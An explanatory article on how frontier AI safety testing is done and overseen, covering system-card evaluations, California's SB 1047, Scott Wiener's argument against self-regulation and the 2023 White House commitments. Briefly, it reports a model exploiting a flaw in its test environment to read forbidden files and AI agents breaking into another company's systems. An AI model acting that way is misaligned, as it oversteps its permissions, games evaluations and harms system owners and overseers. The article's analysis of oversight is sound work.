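# Self-regulation and mandatory oversight of AI safety testing

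## How AI safety testing is done and who can check it

Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI systems have promised to test them for dangerous abilities. Lawmakers in several American states and in the European Union have tried to let outsiders check that the companies keep this promise, and many of the companies have resisted. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote two such bills, argues that this resistance is a reason to doubt the promise.

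The AI systems discussed here are *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Laws usually identify them by the computing power used to train them. The companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, are their *developers*. *Safety testing* means checking, before or after release, whether a model can cause serious harm or help someone cause it, and whether its safeguards work. One form is *red-teaming*, in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. Another is a *dangerous-capability evaluation*, which tests whether a model can do one specific harmful thing, such as help build a biological weapon. Developers rely heavily on these evaluations when deciding whether to release a model.

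### One evaluation, from threat to release

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a *system card* (or model card), a report on the tests and their results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, describes a test for biological and chemical weapons in some detail.

The test starts from a threat taken from the developer's *safety framework*, its published rules on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic's framework has two thresholds for these weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new type. Anthropic first treated a model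 as having reached CB-1 in May 2025, as a precaution, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a comparison of developers' frameworks. The open question for Mythos 5.1 was whether it reached CB-2.

Testing for CB-2 directly would mean developing a weapon, so Anthropic used indirect tests. Specialists worked through catastrophic scenarios with the model and scored its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a web search) to 4 (insight that few experts in the world could supply). The biologists gave a median score of 2. Two of the chemists rated the model about equal to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. In another exercise, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Some of the biologists specialised in plant disease, but graders could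 not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others'.

One of the automated tests came from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. Mythos 5.1 received RNA sequences with scores from an undisclosed experiment, and had to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score well. Dyno has given the same task to 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology, and the model did about as well as the best of them.

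The model passed most of the thresholds Anthropic had set for notable performance on the automated tests. Anthropic still judged that it fell short of CB-2, because human reviewers found that it rarely produced new ideas, accepted weak plans until someone challenged it, sometimes misreported earlier research findings, and presented guesses as firm figures.

Safeguards and the release decision come last. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the general public with classifiers (programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones as they happen), rewards for people who find ways around the blocks, and security against theft of the model. Only vetted customers get Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards. A company can still release a model that crosses a threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes a model that met the company's "Critical" threshold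 for cyberattack, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it with stronger protections.

### Where judgement comes in

Almost every step in that sequence involved a choice that could have gone another way.

Anthropic describes the RNA test as "necessary but insufficient" evidence of an ability to design new biological sequences. It plans to drop an older test, on evading the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on their orders, because it increasingly doubts that a good score means the designs would work in a laboratory. Both judgements seem reasonable, but Anthropic made them itself.

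The threshold is defined in words, so someone has to judge whether mixed results meet it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that Anthropic's policy, unlike its earlier versions, does not specify in advance which results would show a crossing. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews system cards at length, agreed that the next model, Mythos 5.2, had not reached CB-2, but asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold. The wording can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes since the previous report. In the version that *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* records, a model crossed CB-2 if it could "significantly help" a team with moderate resources and expert backing. By September it had to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, which is a stricter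 condition, although the new text also dropped a requirement that the weapon threaten far worse damage than COVID-19. Someone who reads "does not cross CB-2" in an older card and again in a newer one could easily miss that the phrase's meaning has changed.

Test results depend on how hard testers try to draw out a model's full ability, which is called *elicitation*. Models often do better with good prompts, suitable tools and repeated attempts. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports tests of many frontier models under light elicitation. On one measure, the models already came close to the danger threshold, and the researchers thought that more elicitation might show them to be past it.

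Time limits are part of the same problem. In the main RNA test, Mythos 5.1 could run its tools for up to two hours and use up to one million tokens (the chunks of text in which models read and write). Anthropic also ran a version with 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports from an older model's attempts, and Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. Because several conditions changed at once, the comparison cannot show how much the extra time contributed, but it does show that the score depends on the test conditions as well as the model. A weapons programme would not be limited to two hours, and Anthropic warns that time-limited tests may miss part of the risk.

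Testers must also choose which version of the model to test. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will refuse the tasks in a weapons test, which reveals little about what it knows. So Anthropic ran the red-teaming mostly on an earlier "helpful-only" version without that training. But it suspects that this version had somewhat worse scientific judgement than the finished model, and poor scientific judgement was the main reason for ruling out CB-2. Anthropic acknowledges that this modestly lowers its confidence. It had already written that the CB-2 verdict for the previous model, Mythos 5, was "a much less clear judgment" than before.

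Outsiders are poorly placed to judge these results. A model that completes a dangerous task is capable of it, but when a model fails, either it lacks the ability or the testers did not find the way to bring it out, and the published score looks the same in both cases. A developer could report that a model did not cross a threshold in the same words whether it spent three months or an afternoon on elicitation. Fuller reporting helps. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, would have developers spell out the threat behind each test, such as a small group with about $15,000 and at most an undergraduate science degree trying to make one of the most tightly controlled pathogens. Yet readers of the Mythos 5.1 card, which runs to more than 200 pages, still cannot inspect the red-teamers' conversations with the model or try a better prompt.

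### From private practice to permission

Testing arrangements differ in how much of that hidden material people outside the company can see and what they can do about it. The table lists these arrangements from least to most binding.

| Arrangement | Who writes the standard | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private practice | The developer, for its own staff | The developer | Whatever the developer decides |
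| Public promise | The developer, sometimes together with a government | The developer; outsiders can compare the promise with what it publishes | Criticism and loss of reputation |
| Promise with an invited outside tester | The developer | A tester of its choosing, on agreed terms | A critical report, if the terms allow one |
| Legal duty to disclose | The law sets what to publish; the developer writes most of the safety rules | A public authority, working largely from what the developer files | Usually a fine |
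| Legal duty to be audited | The law, a standards body or the developer's own framework | An independent auditor with inside access | An adverse finding, then a fine or an order |
| Permission before release | A public regulator | The regulator, before anyone can use the model | No release |

Under *self-regulation*, companies write the rules for their own conduct and either check their own compliance or choose who checks it. Private practice, public promises and invited testing all work this way. A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise that the law does not require and that carries no legal penalty of its own. Duties to disclose, undergo audits or obtain permission are *mandatory oversight*, because a public body can act when a company breaches them.

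Testing by invitation can be serious work, but it depends on the company's permission. METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that they worked only from the company's own report, and that Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The reviewers expected different terms in future, after an announcement by Anthropic about independent evaluators. For an earlier review, of a section of the February report, METR (2026) published both the original text and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. Outside testers do find problems. One caught Mythos 5.1 exploiting a flaw in its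 test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach, and Anthropic reported this in the system card. No law required any of these reviews, tests or disclosures.

Disclosure laws leave much of the standard for developers to set. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's SB 53, passed in 2025, as a law that relies on companies to design their own risk management and publish the evidence, and empowers public bodies to verify their claims. Such laws can also require an *incident report*, a notice to a public authority that a model caused or nearly caused serious harm. The penalties may be small for large AI companies. According to the San Francisco Public Press, the final version of SB 53 cut the fine for catastrophic incidents from $10 million to $1 million and let companies redact trade secrets from their safety reports.

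In a *third-party audit*, an independent body examines whether a developer follows its own rules or the law. The auditor need not repeat the tests, but has to see enough to judge whether the developer ran them properly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that most outside assessments still rely on public information and publicly available products. It proposes audits based on "deep, secure access to non-public information", graded by assurance levels that set out what a reader must assume to trust the conclusion. With such access, an auditor could tell whether a developer spent three months on elicitation or only an afternoon.

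Governments require companies to get approval before releasing new medicines. If AI models were regulated this way, doubts about a safety test would block a model's release until the company resolved them, whereas a disclosure law lets the company release the model unless someone intervenes.

### The general case for each side

One argument for self-regulation is that developers know their models best and have the versions without safeguards that a proper test requires. They also move faster than legislatures. Anthropic stopped running its older automated tests of AI research skill because recent models had beaten the highest human scores on many of them. A law that named those tests might have kept companies running them for years. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) criticize voluntary measures in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* but grant that they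 let companies try different methods, pursue aims other than reducing legal risk, and follow one approach across countries with different laws. There is also a reasonable case for some secrecy, since a full account of a weapons test, or of how a company guards its models, could help people with harmful aims. The weakness of self-regulation is that it also lets companies drop tests they find inconvenient.

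The argument for oversight starts from a conflict of interest, because the company that decides whether a model is too dangerous to sell also wants to sell it. Hidden information makes this worse. "We don't exactly know what the companies are doing", Wiener said of the developers in Albergotti (2024), *California leads in U.S. efforts to rein in AI*. A later case supports his point. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its bioweapon classifiers had not run on traffic from its human-feedback contractors between May 2025 and April 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access without these classifiers. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so the company's own reviewers did not see the flagged conversations. When Anthropic searched the old transcripts,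 most of those it rated high-risk came from its own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. To its credit, Anthropic published the lapse itself, but the public had no way to learn of it during those eleven months. Competition adds to the pressure, since a developer that tests for longer than its rivals may lose customers to them. A rule that binds every developer reduces that disadvantage.

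## California's SB 1047 and Scott Wiener's argument

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 as his first attempt at a rule binding every large developer. It would have made companies test their largest models for catastrophic dangers, publish a safety plan and pay for an outside audit every year. Both houses of the California legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The debate over the bill led several developers to explain in writing why they did or did not want to be legally required to do what they had already promised.

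### What the final bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to a model if training it took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices. It also applied when someone fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on additional data), if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. A state agency could change the computing thresholds from 2027, but the dollar thresholds would change only with inflation.

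Most of the duties referred to *critical harm*, which meant any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on that scale from a model that acts with little human supervision and does something that would be a crime if a person did it
- other grave harms to public safety of similar severity

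Under the bill, a model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count, so the bill would not have applied to harm from a chatbot repeating a chemistry textbook.

Some duties began before training. The developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut down every copy it controlled, and write a "safety and security protocol", much the same as a safety framework. The protocol had to describe the tests, state when the developer would shut the model down, and be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer followed it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy, and the state Attorney General could demand the full one.

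Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records that would let a third party repeat the tests. It also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, it could not release the model. The developer made that judgement itself, without needing the state's approval. In Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*, Wiener explained that he had rejected proposals for a licence to train large models because he did not want the government choosing which models companies could train.

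From January 2026, an independent auditor with access to unredacted material would check each developer's compliance every year. A senior executive would sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model, if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The bill would also protect employees who took concerns to the state.

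The Attorney General would have enforced the bill's requirements in court. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the developer could have been fined up to 10% of the price of the computing power used for training, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million. A developer that skipped its tests without causing such harm or threat would not have owed this penalty, but the Attorney General could still have asked a judge to order it to comply.

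### Amendments, votes and veto

The legislature amended the bill ten times, according to Plural Policy's bill tracker, *SB 1047* (2024). The most important changes came in August 2024, after Anthropic sent the legislature a long list of requests. Earlier versions would have created a Frontier Model Division, a state office to oversee developers. The final bill dropped it and gave some of its powers to an existing agency and a nine-member board. Fortune (2024) reported that lying to the state about safety became a civil rather than a criminal matter. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" to prevent a model from causing a catastrophe, rather than provide "reasonable assurance" that it would not. The amendments also removed the state's power to collect large penalties for an inadequate safety plan before any harm or imminent threat.

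Some amendments made the bill stricter. The California Assembly's privacy committee proposed yearly audits starting in 2028, among other changes, according to its analysis. The final text moved the start date to 2026.

The Senate passed an early version 32 to 1 in May. The Assembly passed the amended bill 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate agreed to the changes 30 to 9 the next day. By then, eight of California's members of Congress had urged Newsom to veto it, an unusual step for federal politicians on a state bill.

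Newsom (2024) vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing. He objected mainly that the bill selected models by cost and computing power instead of by danger. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone was using the system in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based more firmly on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading.

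Wiener replied that Newsom was faulting the bill for doing both too little and too much. Both complaints could be true if the bill covered the wrong models. Newsom was right that the bill could not have reached a cheap but dangerous model, because the agency had no power to lower the $100 million floor. But the threshold only determined who had to run the tests. No one can know how dangerous a model is until someone examines it, and cost is a crude but workable guide to which models to examine first. The gap Newsom identified was a reason to add small models known to be dangerous, and he did not explain why leaving developers of large models without any duty would make the public safer.

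Wiener later wrote a narrower law, SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025. After AI agents from OpenAI broke into another company's systems in 2026, Wiener said Newsom should have accepted the original bill, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. In November 2026, Wiener won the San Francisco seat in Congress that Nancy Pelosi, an opponent of SB 1047, had held. Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026) reports that he still wants the law to require testing, audits and a shutdown switch.

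### The argument in Wiener's words

In February 2024, Wiener told Albergotti that "you can't just trust people to do what you want them to do", and that companies therefore needed a common standard. "Self-regulation doesn't always work", he added.

In August, Wiener (2024) wrote to Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. He wrote that the bill's core requirement was for the largest developers to carry out "the safety evaluations that they have repeatedly committed to perform", and that the public should not have to depend on "voluntary, unenforceable industry commitments".

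Wiener discussed the companies' resistance in a podcast interview from the same month, Frazier, Wiener and Patja's *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (2024). Some opponents had told him to regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the models themselves. He noticed that they were also fighting bills about harmful uses, and suspected a "desire simply to have no regulation in the public interest whatsoever". After the veto, in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he called the developers' commitments "admirable" but said such promises "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

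None of these statements joins promise, resistance and distrust in a single sentence. Put together, they give roughly this argument:

1. The largest developers have repeatedly promised in public to test their models for catastrophic risks and to reduce the risks they find.
2. SB 1047 would have required little more than that.
3. A company that means to keep a promise loses little when the law requires the same thing.
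4. Many of these companies opposed the bill.
5. Their opposition is therefore some evidence that they want to remain free to break the promise.
6. Nobody can enforce a voluntary promise, and such promises have rarely served the public well.
7. So the public should not rely on self-regulation for safety testing, and the law should require it.

Wiener says outright that the companies promised to do safety testing, that the bill would have required the same testing, and that nobody can enforce the promise. He only hints that the companies' opposition to the bill is a reason to distrust them.

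Even if opposition to the bill proved nothing about companies' intentions, Wiener's argument would have a second, independent support, which is that a company can abandon an unenforceable promise when circumstances change. In a letter of July 23, 2024, opposing the bill as it then stood, Anthropic conceded that it did not believe private companies had adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks. In a letter to Newsom on August 21, it added that nothing stopped a company from making misleading statements about its safety plan or test results. Those admissions support a legal duty whether or not the companies are acting in good faith.

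Wiener's claim that voluntary promises "rarely work out well" is harder to assess. His examples are data privacy and social media, where Congress largely did not regulate technology companies. They show what companies did without a law, but they are weaker evidence of whether companies keep a specific promise to run specific tests.

### What the companies had promised and what the bill added

The conclusion to draw from companies' opposition to SB 1047 depends on how closely the bill matched their safety promises. The two main sets of promises by mid-2024 were the commitments leading developers made at the White House in 2023 and the pledge 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

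| Subject | Promised by mid-2024 | Required by the final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Testing for dangerous abilities before release | The same, with records that let a third party repeat the tests |
| Safety plan | A published framework, with contents largely up to the company | A published protocol with a list of required contents, in force before training |
| Withholding a model | No release if the company cannot keep risks below its own thresholds | No release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
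| Shutdown | Nothing specific | Ability to shut down training and all copies the developer controls |
| Audits | Some testing by outside experts | A yearly audit of compliance, with access to unredacted material |
| Liability | None | The quality of the protocol counts when a court decides whether the developer took reasonable care |
| Penalties | Loss of reputation | Up to 10% and then 30% of training compute cost after harm or imminent threat; court orders at any time |

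SB 1047's requirements on tests, safety plans and withholding dangerous models closely matched commitments the companies had already signed. Anthropic described the protocols in the bill as "broadly similar in spirit" to the frameworks that it, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. The bill's provisions on shutdown, audits, liability and penalties went beyond anything the companies had signed.

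Wiener sometimes overstated how closely the bill matched the companies' promises. He told Frazier, his interviewer, that it did "nothing more" than ask the companies to test and reduce risks as they had promised, although in the same conversation he mentioned that developers would have to be able to shut their models down. He was more accurate in his letter to Lofgren, where he called testing the "heart" of the bill.

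Some of the bill's additions would not have burdened a company that intended to keep its commitments. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can presumably shut it down already. An audit costs money and exposes secrets to an outsider, but a company that follows its own plan should mostly pass. Wiener could similarly argue that a fine for breaking a promise adds no burden for a company that keeps it.

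That reply works only if a court can tell whether a company has kept its promise. Anthropic gave a reason to doubt this. Its leaders, including the chief executive, had spent months drafting its framework, but applying it to a product launch for the first time still "uncovered many ambiguities". A sincere company could follow its plan as it understood it and still be sued by a state official who interpreted "reasonable care" differently. For such a company, the bill would have changed who decided whether its tests were good enough, but little about which tests it ran.

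### How much opposition should lower trust

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that before hearing about the bill, an observer thinks there is a 70% chance that a company will keep its testing promise. Call companies that will keep it *keepers* and the others *breakers*. Suppose also that 90% of breakers would oppose the bill because it would punish what they plan to do, and that 60% of keepers would oppose it because of the audits, the lawsuits or a preference for federal law.

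Of 100 such companies, 70 will keep their promise, and 42 of those oppose the bill. The other 30 will break theirs, and 27 of those oppose it. An opponent therefore has a 42 in 69 chance, or 61%, of keeping its promise, only nine points below the 70% for all the companies.

Suppose instead that the bill matches the promise so closely that only 20% of keepers would oppose it. Then 14 keepers and 27 breakers oppose it, and the chance that an opponent is a keeper falls to 14/41, or 34%. An observer who began by trusting the company should now expect it to break its promise. The two cases differ only in how many keepers would have their own reasons to object.

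In general, the observer multiplies the starting odds of 7 to 3 by the ratio between the two rates of opposition. If keepers and breakers are equally likely to oppose a bill, the ratio is 1 and the observer learns nothing from opposition. That could happen if breakers hid their intentions by staying quiet, or if every company fought regulation out of habit. The same method applies to companies that don't oppose the bill. With the first set of numbers, these would be 28 keepers and 3 breakers, so the observer could be about 90% confident that such a company is a keeper.

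The argument also assumes that everyone at a company holds the same view. A researcher at a leading company told The Nation (2024) that colleagues who worked on safety seemed "broadly supportive" of SB 1047 and were annoyed by Anthropic's July letter. When a company's policy staff oppose a bill, the people who run its tests may not agree, and their intentions matter most to whether the company keeps its promise.

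A good objection to SB 1047 is therefore a reason to doubt the bill. It also makes it more likely that the bill's opponents are honest, which weakens the case for distrusting them.

### The objections and the replies

#### Federal or state law

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill on August 21, after the main amendments, but said little against the individual duties it imposed. It argued that biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security, that federal agencies had the expertise to manage them, and that states would compete with the federal government for scarce specialists. It also argued that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow American companies.

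Wiener agreed that federal law would be better but doubted that it would come, since by his account Congress had passed almost no major technology law since the 1990s. If Congress did act, it could override California, and the bill did not apply where federal law preempted it. On expertise, the bill required state officials to keep their audit rules consistent with federal guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the US AI Safety Institute. Anthropic accepted that national security might in theory be a federal responsibility, but feared that Congress would not act in time.

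Events have supported Wiener and Anthropic's view on the timing. When Wiener won his seat in November 2026, he said he had hoped Congress would act decisively by the end of the year, but that this did not seem to be happening. Newsroom America also reports that he pointed to a proposal from Representative Ro Khanna as a model for a strong federal regulator. Khanna was among the members of Congress who worked against SB 1047 in 2024, which suggests that some people who said they wanted federal rules instead of state ones were sincere.

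OpenAI's case is less clear. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recommended to the Senate in 2023 that the government license powerful models, which is more than SB 1047 demanded. Yet in its letter, OpenAI endorsed federal bills that it described as supporting the AI Safety Institute, widening access to research computing and funding AI education, with no mention of a duty to test. It also listed the White House commitments among existing federal efforts, and so used a voluntary promise to help argue against a law that would have made testing compulsory. Of all the company statements, this one fits Wiener's suspicion best. But a company that intended to keep its promise could still have written it, because a company that sincerely preferred one national rule would oppose any state bill, however closely it matched the promise.

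#### Penalties before harm

In its July letter, Anthropic proposed instead that companies be required to publish a safety plan and tell the truth about it, without the state prescribing the contents. A company would share liability for a catastrophe if a weak plan had contributed to it. Anthropic thought this would suit a young field, where officials might well be wrong about which precautions work. It also accepted a duty to try to train its models to refuse to help terrorists plan attacks. It contrasted this with the position of a laptop manufacturer, whom nobody blames when a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, because a laptop cannot refuse.

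Waiting until harm occurs to penalize a company works poorly when the harm is too large to compensate. A company cannot pay for an epidemic, so the threat of damages deters it less than the danger warrants. Anthropic saw an advantage in a system where sceptics "can choose not to mitigate against risks they don't believe in" at their own peril, but most of the peril would fall on other people. Wiener answered that punishing someone afterwards can be useless "because then the train has already left the station".

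The final bill was a compromise that allowed penalties only after harm or an imminent threat, though court orders and audits could come earlier. In its letter to Newsom, Anthropic called the new version "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and judged that "its benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It still worried that state rules for auditors could reintroduce prescriptive enforcement, that the Attorney General's power to seek court orders was broad, and that 72 hours was too short for incident reports (it had asked for 15 days). It expected the burden to be manageable for a company like itself.

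That judgement matters for the probability estimate because it shows that an honest company did not have to oppose the bill. Anthropic, which the bill would have covered, read the final text closely and found it tolerable. It still had doubts, so honest companies could disagree about the bill, but its refusal to back the earlier draft in July shows how much the amendments changed the bill. Opposition to the August version is therefore stronger evidence of reluctance to be checked than opposition to the earlier draft.

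#### Regulating models or uses

Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist and investor, objected in KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* that the bill regulated "hypothetical risks of the technology rather than concrete risks of actual applications". On this view, the law should target people who use a model to write malware, because the same model can also write poetry. Newsom reasoned similarly in part of his veto message.

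Wiener replied that the state could do both. He argued that misuse should be illegal, and that a developer that can reasonably make its model less likely to help shut down the electric grid should also do so.

Ng's approach makes sense for many AI problems. Whether a hiring tool discriminates, for example, depends on how an employer uses it, and the employer is easy to find. The approach is less suited to the harms in SB 1047. Building a biological weapon or attacking a power grid is already a crime, so another rule against the use would add little, and people willing to kill thousands are unlikely to obey it. Mowshowitz, responding to the veto, pointed out that a government has no good way to enforce limits on use once a dangerous system is available. The developer can act before then, and the companies had already accepted that role in their own promises.

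#### Open models

Wiener gave his least complete answer to the objection about open-source models, which developers publish for anyone to download and modify. Critics including Fei-Fei Li, another Stanford computer scientist, feared the bill would harm open models and the university research that relies on them. Ng warned that the threat of lawsuits would make large companies stop sharing their models, leaving startups to spend money on lawyers and auditors.

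Wiener had changed the bill to meet some of these concerns. Developers did not have to be able to shut down copies outside their control, and anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a model became responsible for the result. But the developer's safety plan still had to explain how its tests dealt with later modifications, which the bill defined to include removing safeguards. Anyone can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, and the developer cannot take the model back. A company might therefore run every test it had promised and conclude that the law allowed it to sell access to a model but not to publish it.

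Frazier asked how the developer of an open model could give reasonable assurance that a foreign criminal would not misuse it. Wiener said that he was not a technologist, and that Meta, which publishes its Llama models openly, says it does the testing. His reply addresses the complaint that testing is impossible, but not what a company should do if the test goes badly. In *The misguided backlash against California’s SB-1047*, Gary Marcus asked why open-source developers should be exempt if they cannot show that their products are safe. He has a point about the public's interest, since publishing a dangerous model is harder to undo than selling access to one. But Meta's opposition to the bill is weak evidence about whether to trust the company, because it had a business reason to fear the bill whether or not it meant to keep its testing promise.

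#### Immature science

Lofgren had complained that the bill relied on safety standards that "do not yet exist" and addressed speculative dangers at the expense of present ones. Wiener answered that federal standards-setters had just published a detailed draft on the misuse of powerful models, and that the bill referred to evolving guidance to avoid going out of date. He argued that a legislature that waited for complete standards would never pass anything. He also listed nine other AI bills before the legislature, on subjects such as deepfakes and discrimination, to show that California was not neglecting present harms.

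In the podcast interview, Wiener replied more sharply that developers could not credibly tell legislators that no tests for catastrophic risks existed while telling governments that they ran such tests.

Still, running a test is easier than knowing what it proves, as Anthropic's doubts about its own CB-2 verdicts show. Immature science is therefore a much better reason to oppose having courts decide whether a developer's precautions were adequate than to oppose requiring developers to run tests and publish them. Mowshowitz argued in *Guide to SB 1047* that the final bill mainly added transparency to existing law. That part would have worked even with imperfect tests, because outsiders could have seen a developer's plan and a redacted audit report, and known when the developer departed from them.

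Lofgren also warned that companies might leave California or withhold models from it, and OpenAI quoted the warning in its letter. Wiener said opponents had made the same prediction about the state's data privacy law and been wrong. The bill's duties would have applied to any covered developer doing business in California, so a developer could not have avoided them by moving its head office to Texas.

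#### Protecting the largest companies

Heavy rules can help big companies by keeping smaller rivals out. Frazier raised this worry with Wiener, saying that large developers might later shape the bill's vaguer definitions to suit themselves. Wiener replied that Google and Meta opposed the bill, which would be odd if it had been written for their benefit. He also stressed the $100 million threshold, which left out nearly every startup. But the threshold would have risen only with inflation, so if training budgets grew faster than prices, younger companies would have come under the rules over time.

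By 2026 Wiener's critics were also suspicious of the support he received from the industry. According to Newsroom America, his campaign for Congress received more than $3 million from Public First Action, a group that favours AI regulation and gets substantial funding from Anthropic. Wiener said he had earned the group's backing by getting AI rules passed before any other American legislator. The money came long after SB 1047, so it cannot explain the bill's contents. But a company may support regulation because it already meets the standard or because it expects compliance to cost its competitors more, so its motives need as much scrutiny as those of a company that opposes regulation.

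## The 2023 White House commitments and how far companies kept them

The promises that Wiener wanted to turn into law began with eight voluntary commitments, which the Biden administration announced on July 21, 2023. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first seven companies to agree to them. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

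### What the companies promised

The July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), lists eight things each company would do:

1. have its own staff and outsiders red-team its models
2. share information about dangers with other companies and with governments
3. protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy)
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws
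5. help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, for example with watermarks
6. publish a report on each major new model, including its safety tests
7. do research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, and teach people about the technology

The dispute over safety testing mostly concerns red-teaming. The companies promised "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems" to examine how people might misuse a model, how it might harm society and whether it endangered national security. They would develop a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed red-teaming regime", with help from independent experts, for every major public release the commitments covered. They would pay particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; models that use tools or control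 physical systems; models that copy themselves; and bias and discrimination. They also promised to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures.

This wording sets no minimum amount of testing and no pass mark, and none of the eight commitments obliges a company to hold back a model that does badly. The White House's introduction says companies must make products safe before the public gets them, but the red-teaming commitment does not say the tests must come before release. KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* nonetheless described the commitments as the first time all seven companies had agreed to let outside experts test their systems before release. AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) pointed out that nobody had said who would do the auditing or hold the companies to account.

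### Which models, and for how long

The July commitments covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. A company could therefore keep selling those models, or release a weaker one, with no obligation under the commitments to test them. The think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out this clause three days after the announcement.

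For the September signers, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) applied the red-teaming promise to models that surpassed the company's own previous best, rather than the industry frontier. The September clause would have covered a Cohere model that was better than Cohere's earlier ones but weaker than GPT-4, which the July clause would not. Without this change, companies well behind the leaders could have signed the promise and never had to act on it. But the September text also weakened the promise, because it required companies to attend to the five subjects only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

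Neither text specifies whether "current" means at the time a company signed or at the time it releases a model. If it means the time of signing, the July promise came to cover more and more models as the technology improved. If it means the time of release, a July signer that always stayed slightly behind the leader would never have to test its models under the promise. A developer accused of releasing a model without proper testing can often reply, perhaps correctly, that the commitments did not apply to that model.

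The companies also said they intended to keep the commitments "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The White House called the July commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". Bruce Reed, who was in charge of AI policy there, told an interviewer that they were "a bridge to where we need to go". A year later, OpenAI cited these temporary commitments in opposing SB 1047, a bill that proposed one version of the binding rules meant to replace them.

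OpenAI could fairly answer that it never agreed to support every bill on the subject, and the clause leaves unclear whether a state law would count as regulation. The clause also carries a risk for the public, because a company might argue that a testing law weaker than its promise had released it from the rest of that promise.

### How Wang and colleagues scored the companies

The White House set up no system to check whether the companies kept their commitments. The most thorough check came two years later, when Wang and three colleagues from Brown, Harvard and Stanford scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase in the text of the eight commitments.

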